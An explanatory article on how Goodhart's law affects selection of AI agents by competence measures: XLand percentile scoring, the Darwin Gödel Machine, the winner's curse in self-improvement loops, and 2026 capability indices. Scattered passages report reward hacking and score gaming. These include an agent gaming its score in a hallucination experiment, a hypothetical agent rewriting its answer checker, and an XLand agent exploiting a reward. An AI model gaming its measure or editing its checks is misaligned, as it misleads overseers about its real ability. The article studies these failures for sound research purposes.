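# Goodhart's law in open-ended agent training: how a measure of general competence can be gamed

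## Selecting agents by a measure of competence

Goodhart's law is the adage that a number that tracks something well tends to stop tracking it once people use the number to guide decisions. The British economist Charles Goodhart stated it in 1975 while working on monetary policy at the Bank of England. Writers have since applied it to schools, hospitals, policing and machine learning. In machine learning, it is relevant to any system that developers improve by keeping whatever scores well on a measure.

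Open-ended training creates many opportunities for Goodhart's law to apply. Developers keep a changing population of AI agents (programs that choose actions to complete tasks) and a changing supply of tasks, and no final task marks the end of training. They rely on some measure of general competence to decide which agents to copy and which tasks to use.

### The law and its vocabulary

In the early 1970s central banks began to steer inflation through the money supply. Each bank tended to pick the monetary aggregate (one of several ways of counting the money in an economy) that had so far shown the most stable relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and those of the chosen aggregates had fared worst, according to a first-person account by Goodhart that a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018). In 1975 he told a conference in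 Sydney that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ..." He writes in the account that he meant this as a throwaway line, based on limited observation. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) starts from that line.

Most people know the law in the words of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her paper, *'Improving ratings'* (1997), was about the spread of auditing in British universities.

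In Britain, for example, officials for years judged schools partly by how many exams their pupils passed at grade C or better. The count was a proxy for children's learning, meaning that it stood in for that goal but matched it only in part. Moving a pupil from a D to a C raised the count, but moving one from a C to an A did not, so schools concentrated on pupils at the border between C and D.

Open-ended training aims for competence across a wide range of tasks, including tasks that nobody has written yet. No one can compute that competence directly, so designers instead compute a number or set of numbers for each agent, called the measure or score.

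### Why open-ended training needs a measure

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) calls a system open-ended for a given observer if its outputs are both novel and learnable. Outputs are novel if, however much the observer has learned, some later output is always harder to predict. They are learnable if studying more of the past outputs helps the observer predict later ones better. A television showing static doesn't meet the definition, because an observer soon learns the pattern of the noise and nothing new follows. AdA, an agent trained in a simulated world with 25 billion task variants, meets it for a while, but novelty began to level off after about a month of training.

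That definition does not require competence. An observer can find a stream of agents novel and learnable even if none of them is much good at anything, so designers who want competence have to add a measure of it.

Researchers also need a measure of competence for practical reasons. In an early large example, *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes agents trained at DeepMind in XLand, a simulated 3D world where a program generates the terrain, objects and rules of each game. The rules allow more than 10³⁷ different two-player games. Many are too easy or too hard for a given agent to learn from, and no one could test an agent on more than a tiny fraction of them. The team wanted agents that were capable across the whole space of games, and used success at unseen test tasks as "one of the proxies to this goal".

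### Two ways to run a round of selection

Selection means using a measure to decide which members of a population to keep, copy or extend. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) introduced a widely used form of it. Many neural networks train in parallel, each with its own hyperparameters, which are settings, such as the learning rate, that govern training. Each network learns by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the network's weights in the direction that most improves a training objective. The algorithm periodically scores each network, for example by its average return in a game. Once a network has trained for long enough since its last change of settings, the algorithm compares it with the rest of the population. If the network lags behind, the algorithm replaces its weights and settings with those of a better network,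 then perturbs the copied settings at random or draws fresh ones. Training then resumes. At the end, the developers take the network with the highest score.

The score used for selection can differ from the objective that gradient descent follows, and Jaderberg and colleagues designed the method around that difference. Their toy example has two numbers to learn, θ₀ and θ₁, and a score of 1.2 − (θ₀² + θ₁²), which is highest when both are zero. Training can only follow a distorted version of this score, 1.2 − (h₀θ₀² + h₁θ₁²), where h₀ and h₁ are the settings. Two networks start at (0.9, 0.9), one with settings (1, 0) and the other with (0, 1). Without copying and perturbing, each network drives one number to zero and leaves the other at 0.9, so both stall at a score of about 0.4. With copying and perturbing, a network that has driven one number to zero can acquire a setting that lets it reduce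 the other.

So selection can correct for a gap between the training objective and the score. In the toy example, the score is the goal and is easy to measure. In the paper's translation experiment, the score was BLEU, which counts overlaps between a machine's translation and human reference translations. BLEU is only a proxy for good translation, so selecting on it can favor models that score higher without translating better.

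The second form evolves the code of agents and keeps an archive, a store of past agents from which new ones can descend. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, start with a single coding agent: a language model together with the program around it, which supplies its tools, prompts and working procedure. The model stays frozen and only the program changes. One round on SWE-bench, a benchmark of repair tasks in real software repositories, goes like this:

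1. The algorithm draws a parent from the archive. An agent's chance rises with its benchmark score and falls with the number of working children it already has, but never reaches zero.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark run, proposes a feature, and writes that feature into its own code. The result is a child.
3. The algorithm scores the child on 10 tasks. If the child can still edit code, it faces 50 more. A child that solves over 40% of those 60 tasks and ranks in the archive's top two goes on to a total of 200.
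4. A child that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, whatever its score. The algorithm discards the others.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of its SWE-bench tasks, against 20.0% for the first agent. Twice in its lineage (the agent and its ancestors), at rounds 4 and 56, a child scored below its parent. A population-based run might well have overwritten those children. The archive softens selection by keeping them, but agents with higher scores still tend to leave more descendants. Zhang and colleagues state the assumption behind the whole loop, which is that a higher benchmark score indicates better coding ability and hence a better ability to self-modify.

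### Choosing agents, choosing tasks, reporting progress

XLand uses a measure of competence for several purposes within one system. Stooke and colleagues selected agents using population-based training. They replaced one agent with a copy of another only if the other did at least as well at every level of a range of scores on a validation set, and better at one or more levels.

A filter determined which tasks each agent trained on. A candidate task passed only if the agent seldom scored high on it, the agent reliably beat a control player that acted at random, and the control player scored badly. The filter tested these conditions with ten trial episodes per player. Population-based training copied and mutated the filter's thresholds, so the measure used to select agents also indirectly influenced which tasks they trained on.

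The team reported progress on a separate, fixed test set of 11,746 tasks, which it did not use for training or selection. This matters because a score used to select an agent is a poor measure of how good that agent is.

Zhang and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine on Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, and used 50 of its tasks to select agents. From the first agent to the best one, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on those 50 tasks and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The first agent, which had not been selected, scored about the same on both sets, while the best agent scored about seven points lower on the full benchmark. Sampling error on 50 tasks is also about seven points, so this single comparison is weak evidence, but selection would produce a gap in this direction.

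Most of the improvement still looks real. The SWE-bench run never used Polyglot, but its best agent scored 28.9% on it, double the first agent's 14.2%. Transfer was weaker in the other direction, with the best agent from the Polyglot run scoring 24.5% on SWE-bench, against the first agent's 20.0%.

### Shortcuts without intent

In economics, Goodhart's law usually involves people who respond to a rule. Hennessy and Goodhart model a statistician who publishes a prediction formula, of the kind lenders use to score borrowers. The people it is applied to knowingly alter their own data until further manipulation would cost them more than they would gain. Other things equal, they make the largest changes to the items that carry the most weight in the formula.

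Selection can move a population of agents away from the goal even if no agent wants this or represents the score. Suppose one agent in twenty has a shortcut, a trait that raises the score on the tasks used for selection but does not help elsewhere, and that agents with the shortcut leave 1.2 copies for every copy the others leave. The ratio of agents with the shortcut to agents without it starts at 1 to 19 and grows by a factor of 1.2 each round. It is about even after sixteen rounds, and after thirty rounds more than nine agents in ten have the shortcut.

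Training a single agent by gradient descent can also instil unintended shortcuts. Gradient descent calculates how each weight in a network affects the objective and adjusts it accordingly, whereas selection copies whole agents, including any traits that did not contribute to their scores. Selection uses the score only to compare agents, so developers can select on quantities that gradient descent cannot optimise directly, such as the share of benchmark tasks solved. Because new agents inherit traits from the selected ones, a shortcut that arises once can spread to the whole population.

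The Darwin Gödel Machine is a less clear case, because its variations are not random. A parent agent reads a record of its benchmark performance and proposes a change in response. Zhang and colleagues warn that if benchmarks miss qualities such as safety and robustness, this loop could amplify misalignment over successive generations. They report no harmful or malicious behaviour in the agents it produced, although one agent gamed its score in a side experiment on hallucination.

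Drift is a growing gap between the measure and the goal across generations, whether or not any agent aims at it. Gaming is raising the measure by means that do not serve the goal. When an agent does this in training, researchers also call it reward hacking or objective hacking. Drift can occur without gaming, for instance when agents that score well by luck keep winning, and the reverse can happen if the developers catch a gaming agent before it leaves descendants.

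### Four variants of the law

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) classify the ways a measure can diverge from a goal. In their basic model, a regulator cares about a goal G but can act only on a measure M, and keeps every state of the world in which M is at least some cutoff c. They count evolutionary selection, where each generation derives from the survivors of the last, as another form of selection pressure. As a running example, suppose that designers want agents that are good at programming in general, and score two hundred coding agents on the same fifty repair tasks.

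- *Regressional*: the top scorer owes part of its lead to luck on those fifty tasks, so selecting for the score also selects for luck.
- *Extremal*: skill and score rise together among ordinary agents, but repeated selection pushes scores into a range where the old relationship no longer holds, and the last few points may come from quirks of the fifty tasks.
- *Causal*: the designers themselves intervene, say by drilling every agent in the format of the fifty tasks, which lifts the scores and weakens the tie to skill that had made them informative.
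- *Adversarial*: an agent whose aims differ from the designers' acts on the measure, for instance by rewriting the program that checks its answers.

Selection alone can produce regressional and extremal effects, so a population can drift even when no agent is gaming the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that the regressional kind is unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) adds that the variants tend to appear in order as optimisation increases, with regressional first, then causal, extremal and adversarial. If that is right, a check on a lightly selected population may find only noise, and offers little assurance about the same population a hundred rounds later.

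The adversarial variant of Goodhart's law could arise even in a population that started from one harmless program. Demski and Garrabrant argue that a large and rich enough search space is bound to contain some candidates that implement adversarial strategies, even if nobody set out to build one. Programs that can rewrite their own code make up a very rich space. Zhang and colleagues did not let their agents change how the archive was maintained or how parents were chosen, and left making these processes modifiable to future work.

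## What a measure of general competence counts and leaves out

Stooke and colleagues, who built XLand, gave no strict definition of general capability, but they listed three requirements for a score that measures it. An agent should fail catastrophically (never earn any reward) on as few tasks as possible. It should be competent on as many tasks as possible. Broad ability should count for more than narrow expertise. The score they designed follows this list closely, but the simplified versions they used to pick agents follow it less closely.

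### How XLand scored an agent

An XLand episode lasts 900 time steps, and an agent earns one point for every step in which it meets its goal, such as holding a yellow sphere. The highest possible total varies greatly between games, so an average of raw totals would mostly reflect the games that offer the most points. Even an average of rescaled totals could hide complete failure on a small group of games. Judging each agent by its worst game would expose such failures, but a single impossible game would give every agent a zero.

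Stooke and colleagues began by putting all games on a common scale. They define three quantities for an agent π, a goal g and a pool Π of existing agents:

- perf(π | g, Π) is the lowest return that π can expect on g, averaged over worlds, whichever agents from Π it plays with and whatever goals they have.
- norm(g | Π) is the highest perf that any mixture of agents from Π reaches on g, where a mixture picks among several agents at random with fixed probabilities.
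- The normalised score of π on g is perf(π | g, Π) ÷ norm(g | Π).

If the best known mixture is guaranteed 300 points however the other players behave, and an agent is guaranteed 240, the agent scores 0.8. The team divided by the best known mixture's guaranteed score because nobody knew the best possible return, so an agent's score depends on which agents are in the pool.

They then sorted each agent's normalised scores from lowest to highest and took percentiles 0 to 50, which gives 51 numbers per agent. Percentile 0 is the score on the agent's worst game, and percentile 50 is its median score. If the scores are zero up to the 5th percentile and positive above it, the agent earns some reward in about 95% of games. The team called this share participation. Because the measure omits percentiles above 50, an agent that masters fewer than half of the games and fails at the rest gets no credit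 for the games it mastered.

One agent counts as better than another only if it scores at least as high at all 51 percentiles and higher at one or more. Economists call this Pareto dominance. If each agent scores higher than the other at some percentile, neither counts as better.

### An example with three agents

Suppose three agents get these normalised scores on five tasks:

| Agent | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Average | Worst | Median |
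|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

With five tasks, an agent's lowest score is its 0th percentile, its second lowest is the 25th, and its third lowest is the 50th. Linear interpolation gives the percentiles in between.

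A ranks first by average because of its two perfect scores, and B ranks first by worst case. The percentile rule ranks C above A because C's three lowest scores (0.10, 0.40 and 0.50) are all higher than A's (0.00, 0.10 and 0.30). It cannot rank B against A or C, because B is ahead of both at percentile 0 and behind both at percentile 50.

C ranks above A even though A is far better at tasks 1 and 2. Sorting the scores removes any record of which task produced which score, so an agent could forget some skills, acquire equally good new ones and keep the same 51 numbers. The measure also doesn't count improvements above the median. If C's score on task 1 rose from 0.60 to 1.00, none of its percentiles up to 50 would change.

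### From 51 numbers to one

The XLand team trained five generations of agents. Each new population began by partly imitating the best agent of the previous one, its teacher.

In the first two generations, population-based training compared agents by average participation alone. The agents earned reward for reaching their goal, then for undoing it, then for reaching it again. This made them explore, but Stooke and colleagues note that it does not train competence. From the third generation on, the agents trained on the ordinary reward, and one agent could replace another if it scored at least as high at the 10th, 20th and 50th percentiles and the sum of its three scores was more than 1% higher. The team chose the next teacher by participation alone in the first two generations and by the 10th percentile alone after that.

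This narrowing can change which agents survive. In the example above, C scores 0.22, 0.34 and 0.50 at the three percentiles, while B scores 0.20 at each. C now dominates B and could overwrite it, even though B's lowest score is the highest of the three agents'. An agent can fail completely on almost a tenth of the tasks without lowering its 10th percentile score.

Stooke and colleagues do not say why they dropped the other 48 percentiles, but there are practical reasons to drop them. Each percentile is a noisy estimate, and with 51 of them, a tiny reversal at one would often block a copy. The lowest few were also of little use because every agent scored zero on the few percent of test games that turned out to be impossible, for instance those that required making an unwilling opponent hold an object.

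The results on the test set were as follows:

| Best agent after | Participation | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation 2 | 91% | 23% | 79% |
| Generation 5 | 95% | 82% | 112% |

The generation-2 agent earned some reward on almost every task, which is what it was selected for, but on a tenth of the tasks it reached at most 23% of the reference return. This 10th-percentile score rose sharply once the team trained for ordinary reward and selected on percentiles. The team made both changes at once, so the figures don't show how much of the improvement came from selection. Even so, they show how far a designer can get on one part of a goal while another lags. The team had planned for this and switched measures, a step most selection loops don't include.

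The generation-5 agent could reach a median of 112% on the test set because the formula limits scores to between 0 and 100% only for agents in the pool. The test-set pool was a fixed group of agents from earlier in the project, and the generation-5 agent was not among them. If the best mixture of the older agents can be counted on to get 300 points and the generation-5 agent 336, the generation-5 agent scores 112%. A score of 100% therefore means parity with those older agents and does not show how much better an agent could be. On the validation set, the team added the best agent of each generation to the pool, so the same agent could score lower there a generation later.

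### What the test tasks left out

The team used three sets of evaluation tasks, all separate from training:

- The validation set had 2,900 pairings of a world with a game. The other players were an agent that never moves, an agent that acts at random and the best agent of each earlier generation. The team selected agents on this set.
- The test set had 1,678 such pairings, each played with seven fixed co-players, which gives the 11,746 tasks used to report progress. It shared no world or game with the validation set.
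- A further 42 tasks were written by hand, among them versions of Hide and Seek and Capture the Flag. Some of them could arise only very rarely in the generated sets, or not at all.

Even the generated sets reflect decisions about what should count. When the team combined rules at random, fully competitive games almost never came up, so skill at them would have had almost no effect on the score. The team therefore wrote a search procedure to produce such games, then sampled so that each level of competitiveness and balance had equal weight.

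After the team excluded the impossible games, the final agent earned reward in every generated test task. On the 42 hand-written tasks it averaged 585 points out of at most 900, but it never scored in six of them. In one of the six, the agent fell into a chasm and stayed there; its training worlds had never contained a pit without an exit. In another, it had to lead a co-player that was programmed to follow it, and it did not work out how. An agent can therefore earn reward in every generated test task and still fail completely on some tasks that people could easily write. How much a set of unseen tasks can reveal depends on where the tasks come from.

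The score also leaves out how an agent earns its points. In a task called Stop Rolling, an agent earns reward while a sphere is neither on the bottom floor nor in its grip. The generation-4 agent repeatedly lifted and dropped the sphere, earning reward during each fall. The generation-5 agent earned reward by throwing the sphere up the slope and blocking it with its body, which is closer to what the task's name suggests.

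### What later systems kept

DeepMind also normalised the scores of its successor agent, AdA, but used a different reference. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) divided each return by the return of a copy of AdA that had trained further on the evaluation tasks. They also gave AdA several attempts at each task to see whether it improved between attempts.

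The Darwin Gödel Machine dropped almost all of XLand's evaluation method and scored a coding agent by the share of repair tasks it solved. Two agents that each solve 40% of the tasks get the same score even if they have no solved task in common, and a child agent can lose some of its parent's abilities and still score higher. Percentiles up to the median would not have helped, because when each task is either solved or not, an agent that solves 40% of them has a zero at every percentile from 0 to 50, as does one that solves 20%. A single share also takes little compute, which matters when every task requires a long run of a language model.

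### Is general competence one quantity?

All of these scores depend on a choice of tasks. The best-known attempt to avoid that choice is Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which defines the intelligence of an agent π as a weighted sum over every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ, π)

V(μ, π) is the expected total reward of agent π in environment μ, scaled so that it never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces μ. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so the simplest environments count most. No one can compute K exactly, so the formula defines general competence but cannot serve directly as a test.

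However, a program's length depends on the machine that runs it, so any choice of reference machine favours some environments over others. On a computer with a built-in instruction for chess, a chess environment needs only a short program and gets a large weight. Switching machines changes K by no more than a constant, which theorists can often ignore, but a difference of ten bits changes a weight by a factor of about a thousand. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that for any policy a computer can carry out, however foolish, some universal machine puts its score as close to the maximum as one likes.

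The XLand percentiles have the same dependence in a milder form. Adding two more copies each of tasks 1 and 2 to the three-agent example gives A six perfect scores out of nine and raises its median from 0.30 to 1.00. C's median stays at 0.50, so C no longer dominates A, even though neither agent has changed.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) objects to measuring skill, because developers can give a system a high level of skill at almost any fixed task by supplying enough training data or building in knowledge of the task. Chollet proposes measuring how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at tasks that neither has prepared it for. Two agents with the same score can differ greatly by this standard if one needed a thousand times as much practice.

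Stooke and colleagues gave the final agent 100 million further steps of training, about half an hour, on each of a range of hand-written tasks. Its average score rose from 39% to 77% of the 900-point ceiling, while new agents given the same amount of training reached 9%. On an easier version of the task with the following co-player, it went from no reward to consistent success. The percentile score leaves out these gains because it measures only performance without further training. For designers whose goal includes tasks that nobody has written yet, the speed of learning may matter more than the score. Chollet would also count the agent's vast earlier training, so the experiment does not show that the agent was an efficient learner overall.

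An incomplete measure does more damage once agents are selected for scoring well on it. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* examines a 2020 model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which the state of the world is a list of features. True value depends on all the features but the proxy depends on only some, and resources are too limited for every feature to be high at once. In this model, maximizing the proxy drives every feature it omits to the lowest possible level, because any resources used on those features could raise the proxy instead.

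Whether that is harmful overall depends on the case. In one of Neth's examples, the true value is x + y, the proxy is x alone, and limited resources restrict the two features to 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, with neither below zero. Maximising x leads to a point near (4.25, 0), where the true value is about 4.25. That is a loss from a start at (3, 3), where the true value is 6, but a small gain from a start at (2, 2), where it is 4. In another of Neth's examples, the limit is x + y ≤ 5, the true value is x + 2y and the proxy is y, so maximising the proxy also maximises the true value.

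If the features are an agent's skills, the model suggests that selection on a partial measure can help a weak population and later harm a strong one. The model also assumes that all skills compete for resources, which is not always true of agents. The final generation of XLand agents kept improving at both roles in Hide and Seek, a game that was never in their training, probably because they trained on games that called for similar behaviour. When skills support each other, those missing from the measure can improve along with those in it.

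A single number can approximate general competence only for a stated mix of tasks, and only to the extent that the skills being measured rise and fall together. Outside that mix, the number has no fixed meaning. Evidence from late 2026 gives some idea of how well this approximation works for current AI models.

### Single numbers in late 2026

The research group Epoch AI publishes a widely used single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It relies on item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates test-takers' ability and the tests' difficulty together. The explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes how this puts models and benchmarks on one scale, so a model can get a score from whichever benchmarks it has taken. The approach works best when different benchmarks rank models in roughly the same order.

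A model that leads on an overall index can trail in a particular field. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index. Astra scored a record 170 on the mathematics version of the index but trailed Fable by 164 to 167 on the software engineering version. A developer who wants coding agents and chooses between the two models by the overall index would pick the wrong one.

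Choosing different tasks doesn't remove the problem. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, law and biology. Kan and colleagues picked the fields where they expect the best models to matter most, and they criticise rival benchmarks for choosing fields by their share of the economy. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, although they call it bad at software engineering, one of the eleven fields.

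Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the output by the standards it applies to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports a round in October in which Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. It also gives several reasons why benchmark scores do not always match how useful a model is at work, including that many benchmarks contain only tasks that are easy to grade and that developers sometimes train models for the benchmark. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a later round with six newer and older models. None of them met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two at the top of Epoch's own index. One organisation's tasks are a narrow sample, but a leading place on the index evidently does not mean that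 a model can do this work as well as Epoch's staff can.

A score also depends on the set-up of the test. ARC-AGI-3 consists of interactive puzzles and descends from a test that Chollet designed to measure the acquisition of new skills. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on it with the help of an adapter, which is software between the model and the test. The software company MindStudio argues that such an adapter is reasonable if the finished product also preserves a model's reasoning between steps. However, OpenAI's launch chart shows this result beside those of older models that took the test under less favourable conditions, so part of the lead may come from the set-up. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, cautioned that a near-perfect score does not prove general intelligence.

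Such effects matter for systems like the Darwin Gödel Machine, where selection acts on the program around the model. A higher score may reflect a better fit to the test's format as well as better problem-solving.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes perplexity as a single measure of general competence. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training. Lower is better, and researchers usually report its logarithm, called loss. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that a model's intelligence comes mainly from pretraining and that later methods mostly harness it. He wants companies to compare models by perplexity and to base shared safety limits on it.

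Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied within two weeks in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but considers it easy to game as the basis for a limit and thinks it misses much of what makes models capable. By definition, it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn from reward to write code or solve scientific problems. A cap on loss would therefore lead companies to work harder on that stage, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Each company also measures loss on its own private code, so the figures are not comparable.

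According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), Kaplan's data show that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* studies reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. It estimates that scores on Epoch's index rose 52% as fast among models with the same perplexity as among the best such models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If that carried over to the leading companies' models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

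Both comparisons evaluate perplexity against a capability index, which is also a proxy. They are good evidence that perplexity misses something that many benchmarks measure, but they cannot show how much the benchmarks themselves miss. Epoch's results on its own work suggest that the benchmarks miss a good deal.

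## Why the highest score in a large population misleads

A benchmark can score every agent correctly on average and still overrate the agent that comes first. The more agents compete, the more the winner is likely to have benefited from luck, which strengthens the regressional variant of Goodhart's law. A large population also makes the extremal variant more likely, because the top agents may be of a different kind from those the designers used to check the measure.

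### How luck inflates the winning score

Write an agent's score as M = G + noise. G is the agent's true ability in points on the test, and the noise covers everything else that moved the score, such as which tasks happened to come up. Suppose that ability and noise are independent, that both follow normal distributions and that the noise averages zero. The expected ability of an agent with score m is then

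E[G | M = m] = μ + (m − μ) · σ_G² ÷ (σ_G² + σ_N²)

where μ is the population average and σ_G and σ_N are the standard deviations of ability and noise. The fraction is the share of the variation in scores that comes from ability. On average, that share of an agent's lead is real and the rest is luck.

Take a population in which ability has a standard deviation of 2 points and noise one of 3. The variance of the scores is 4 + 9 = 13, their standard deviation is about 3.6, and the real share of any lead is 4/13, or 31%. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 10,000 lies about 3.85 above it. This gives:

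| Candidates | Winner's score above average | Winner's true ability above average | True ability of the ablest candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.0 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| 10,000 | 13.9 | 4.3 | 7.7 |

Multiplying the number of candidates by 100 adds almost five points to the winning score but only 1.5 points to the winner's ability. The population usually contains a more able candidate than the winner, but the score is too noisy to identify it.

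Measuring candidates more accurately can produce a better winner than enlarging the population. If each of the 100 candidates takes nine independent tests and the developers average the results, the noise falls to 1 point. The winner then scores 5.6 points above average, and its true ability is 4.5 points above average. If the developers instead used the same 900 tests to test 900 candidates once each, the winner would score about 11.6 points above average, but its true ability would be only about 3.6 points above average.

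Statisticians call the gap between a winner's score and its true value the winner's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes it in decision analysis, where analysts estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate. Even if no single estimate is biased, the chosen option tends to be worth less than its estimate.

### When the ranking is wrong too

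In the example, every agent's lead shrinks by the same fraction, so a higher score still means higher expected ability. The top scorer is still the best choice, although the developers gain less than they think. This holds only if the noise is the same for all candidates and the developers have no other reason to expect some to be better than others.

Suppose one agent scores 6 points above average on a test with a noise of 3, and another scores 3 points above average on a longer test with a noise of 1. Their expected abilities are 1.8 and 2.4 points above average, so the second agent is the better choice. The Darwin Gödel Machine has this kind of unequal noise because it scores some coding agents on 60 tasks and others on 200. For an agent that can solve 40% of tasks, the sampling error is about 6.3 percentage points on 60 tasks and 3.5 on 200. The system gives the extra tasks to agents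 near the top, which reduces the problem because a lucky agent will probably lose part of its lead on them. More generally, Smith and Winkler recommend shrinking each estimate according to its reliability before comparing estimates.

Ranking a new agent against the one it would replace can also fail. Many self-improving systems propose a change, test it and keep it if the score rises. Suppose a change lowers the agent's true score by one standard deviation of the noise. About one such change in six will still appear to raise the score, and those that do will show an average gain of about half a standard deviation. If the system tries four such changes at a time, with independent errors, at least one will pass in about half of all rounds.

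Hu and Tang (2026) analyse this case in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. They show that if all proposals are equally harmful and each round uses fresh test items, performance declines steadily even though every accepted change appears to be a gain on the test. Trying more candidates per round speeds up the decline. If proposals vary in quality but are harmful on average, the best rule for a single round is to adopt a change only if its measured gain reaches a threshold above zero. With an average true effect of −2 points, a spread of 2 and independent noise of 3, that threshold is 4.5 points.

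In Hu and Tang's experiments, language models from the Qwen family rewrote their own instructions for tasks such as classifying questions or solving school math problems. In each round, the model saw four of its failures and wrote four new instructions. The loop kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a selection set, which it reused in every round. Hu and Tang also measured accuracy on 600 items that the loop never used for selection. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but after that only 4% to 39% of rewrites were real improvements, depending on the setting.

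The final score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 items in the selection set, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. The larger set raised the smaller model's real gain on question classification from 13.7 to 24.2 points, but made no clear difference to real gains on school mathematics.

Hu and Tang found the same inflation in GEPA, a widely used program that evolves instructions for language models. With 16 validation items, GEPA's selection score rose by 38.8 points on question classification, but the real improvement was 19.2 points. On sorting bank customers' queries, the score rose by 18.8 points and real performance by 1.2. On school mathematics, the score rose by 6.2 points while real performance fell by 0.9. A clear gain in the selection score can therefore accompany a large real improvement, almost none, or a small loss.

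Luck can also carry over from one round to the next. If the loop reuses its test items, an incumbent that won partly by luck keeps its inflated score, and a challenger has to beat that score to replace it. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. It may block real improvements, but it also protects the incumbent from harmful changes that happen to score well. It is unclear from their data which matters more. Late in the runs, hardly any challenger was clearly better than the incumbent, and drawing new items each round did not raise the final gain in the one setting where they tried it. Several stricter rules for accepting changes also did no better over whole runs than keeping whatever scored higher. Re-testing winners on new tasks does at least show how much of the gain is real.

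Lock-in would affect a population less if the system measures its members often. Population-based training scores its networks repeatedly, so a new score soon replaces a lucky one. In an archive, if an agent with a lucky score is never measured again, that score keeps raising its chance of becoming a parent.

Evidence from other kinds of search supports the same conclusion, though not always clearly. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examines searches for good training settings. In about 10% of cases, the setting with the best validation result was actually worse than the default or the first one tried.

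In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) searched for reward functions that help an agent learn small grid-world tasks. CMA-ES, an algorithm that concentrates its search around earlier successes, tried 120 candidates, and a random search tried another 120. When Metoyer re-tested the three best candidates from each search with new random seeds, all three from CMA-ES scored lower and all three from the random search scored higher. The top CMA-ES candidate fell from 0.707 to 0.587, while the top random-search candidate rose from 0.610 to 0.632.

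Metoyer attributes the falls to the winner's curse, but proposed this only after seeing the results. It does not explain why the random finalists rose, since they had also come top out of 120. The reward Metoyer finally chose from the CMA-ES search also did better than the one chosen from the random search on a task that neither search had used.

### Errors with heavier tails

With independent, normally distributed error, stricter selection always brings some real gain. It may not if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that very large values are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution.

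Suppose half of the candidates are good (G = 1) and half are poor (G = 0), and only those scoring above a cut-off survive. The table shows, for three kinds of error, what share of the survivors are good. The normal error has a standard deviation of 1, the exponential error exceeds x with probability e^(−x), and the power-law error exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for any x above 1.

| Cut-off | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
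|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87% | 73% | 89% |
| 4 | 98% | 73% | 70% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 58% |

To pass a cut-off of 10, a good candidate needs an error of 9 and a poor one needs an error of 10. Under the normal distribution, an error of 10 is thousands of times rarer than one of 9, so nearly all the candidates that pass are good. Under the power law, it is only slightly rarer, so passing is weak evidence that a candidate is good. The share of good candidates in the power-law column therefore falls as the cut-off rises. A cut-off of 2 keeps more than half of the candidates, and 89% of those kept are good. A cut-off of 10 keeps about one in 840, and only 58% of those are good. At still higher cut-offs the share returns to 50%, the same as with no selection.

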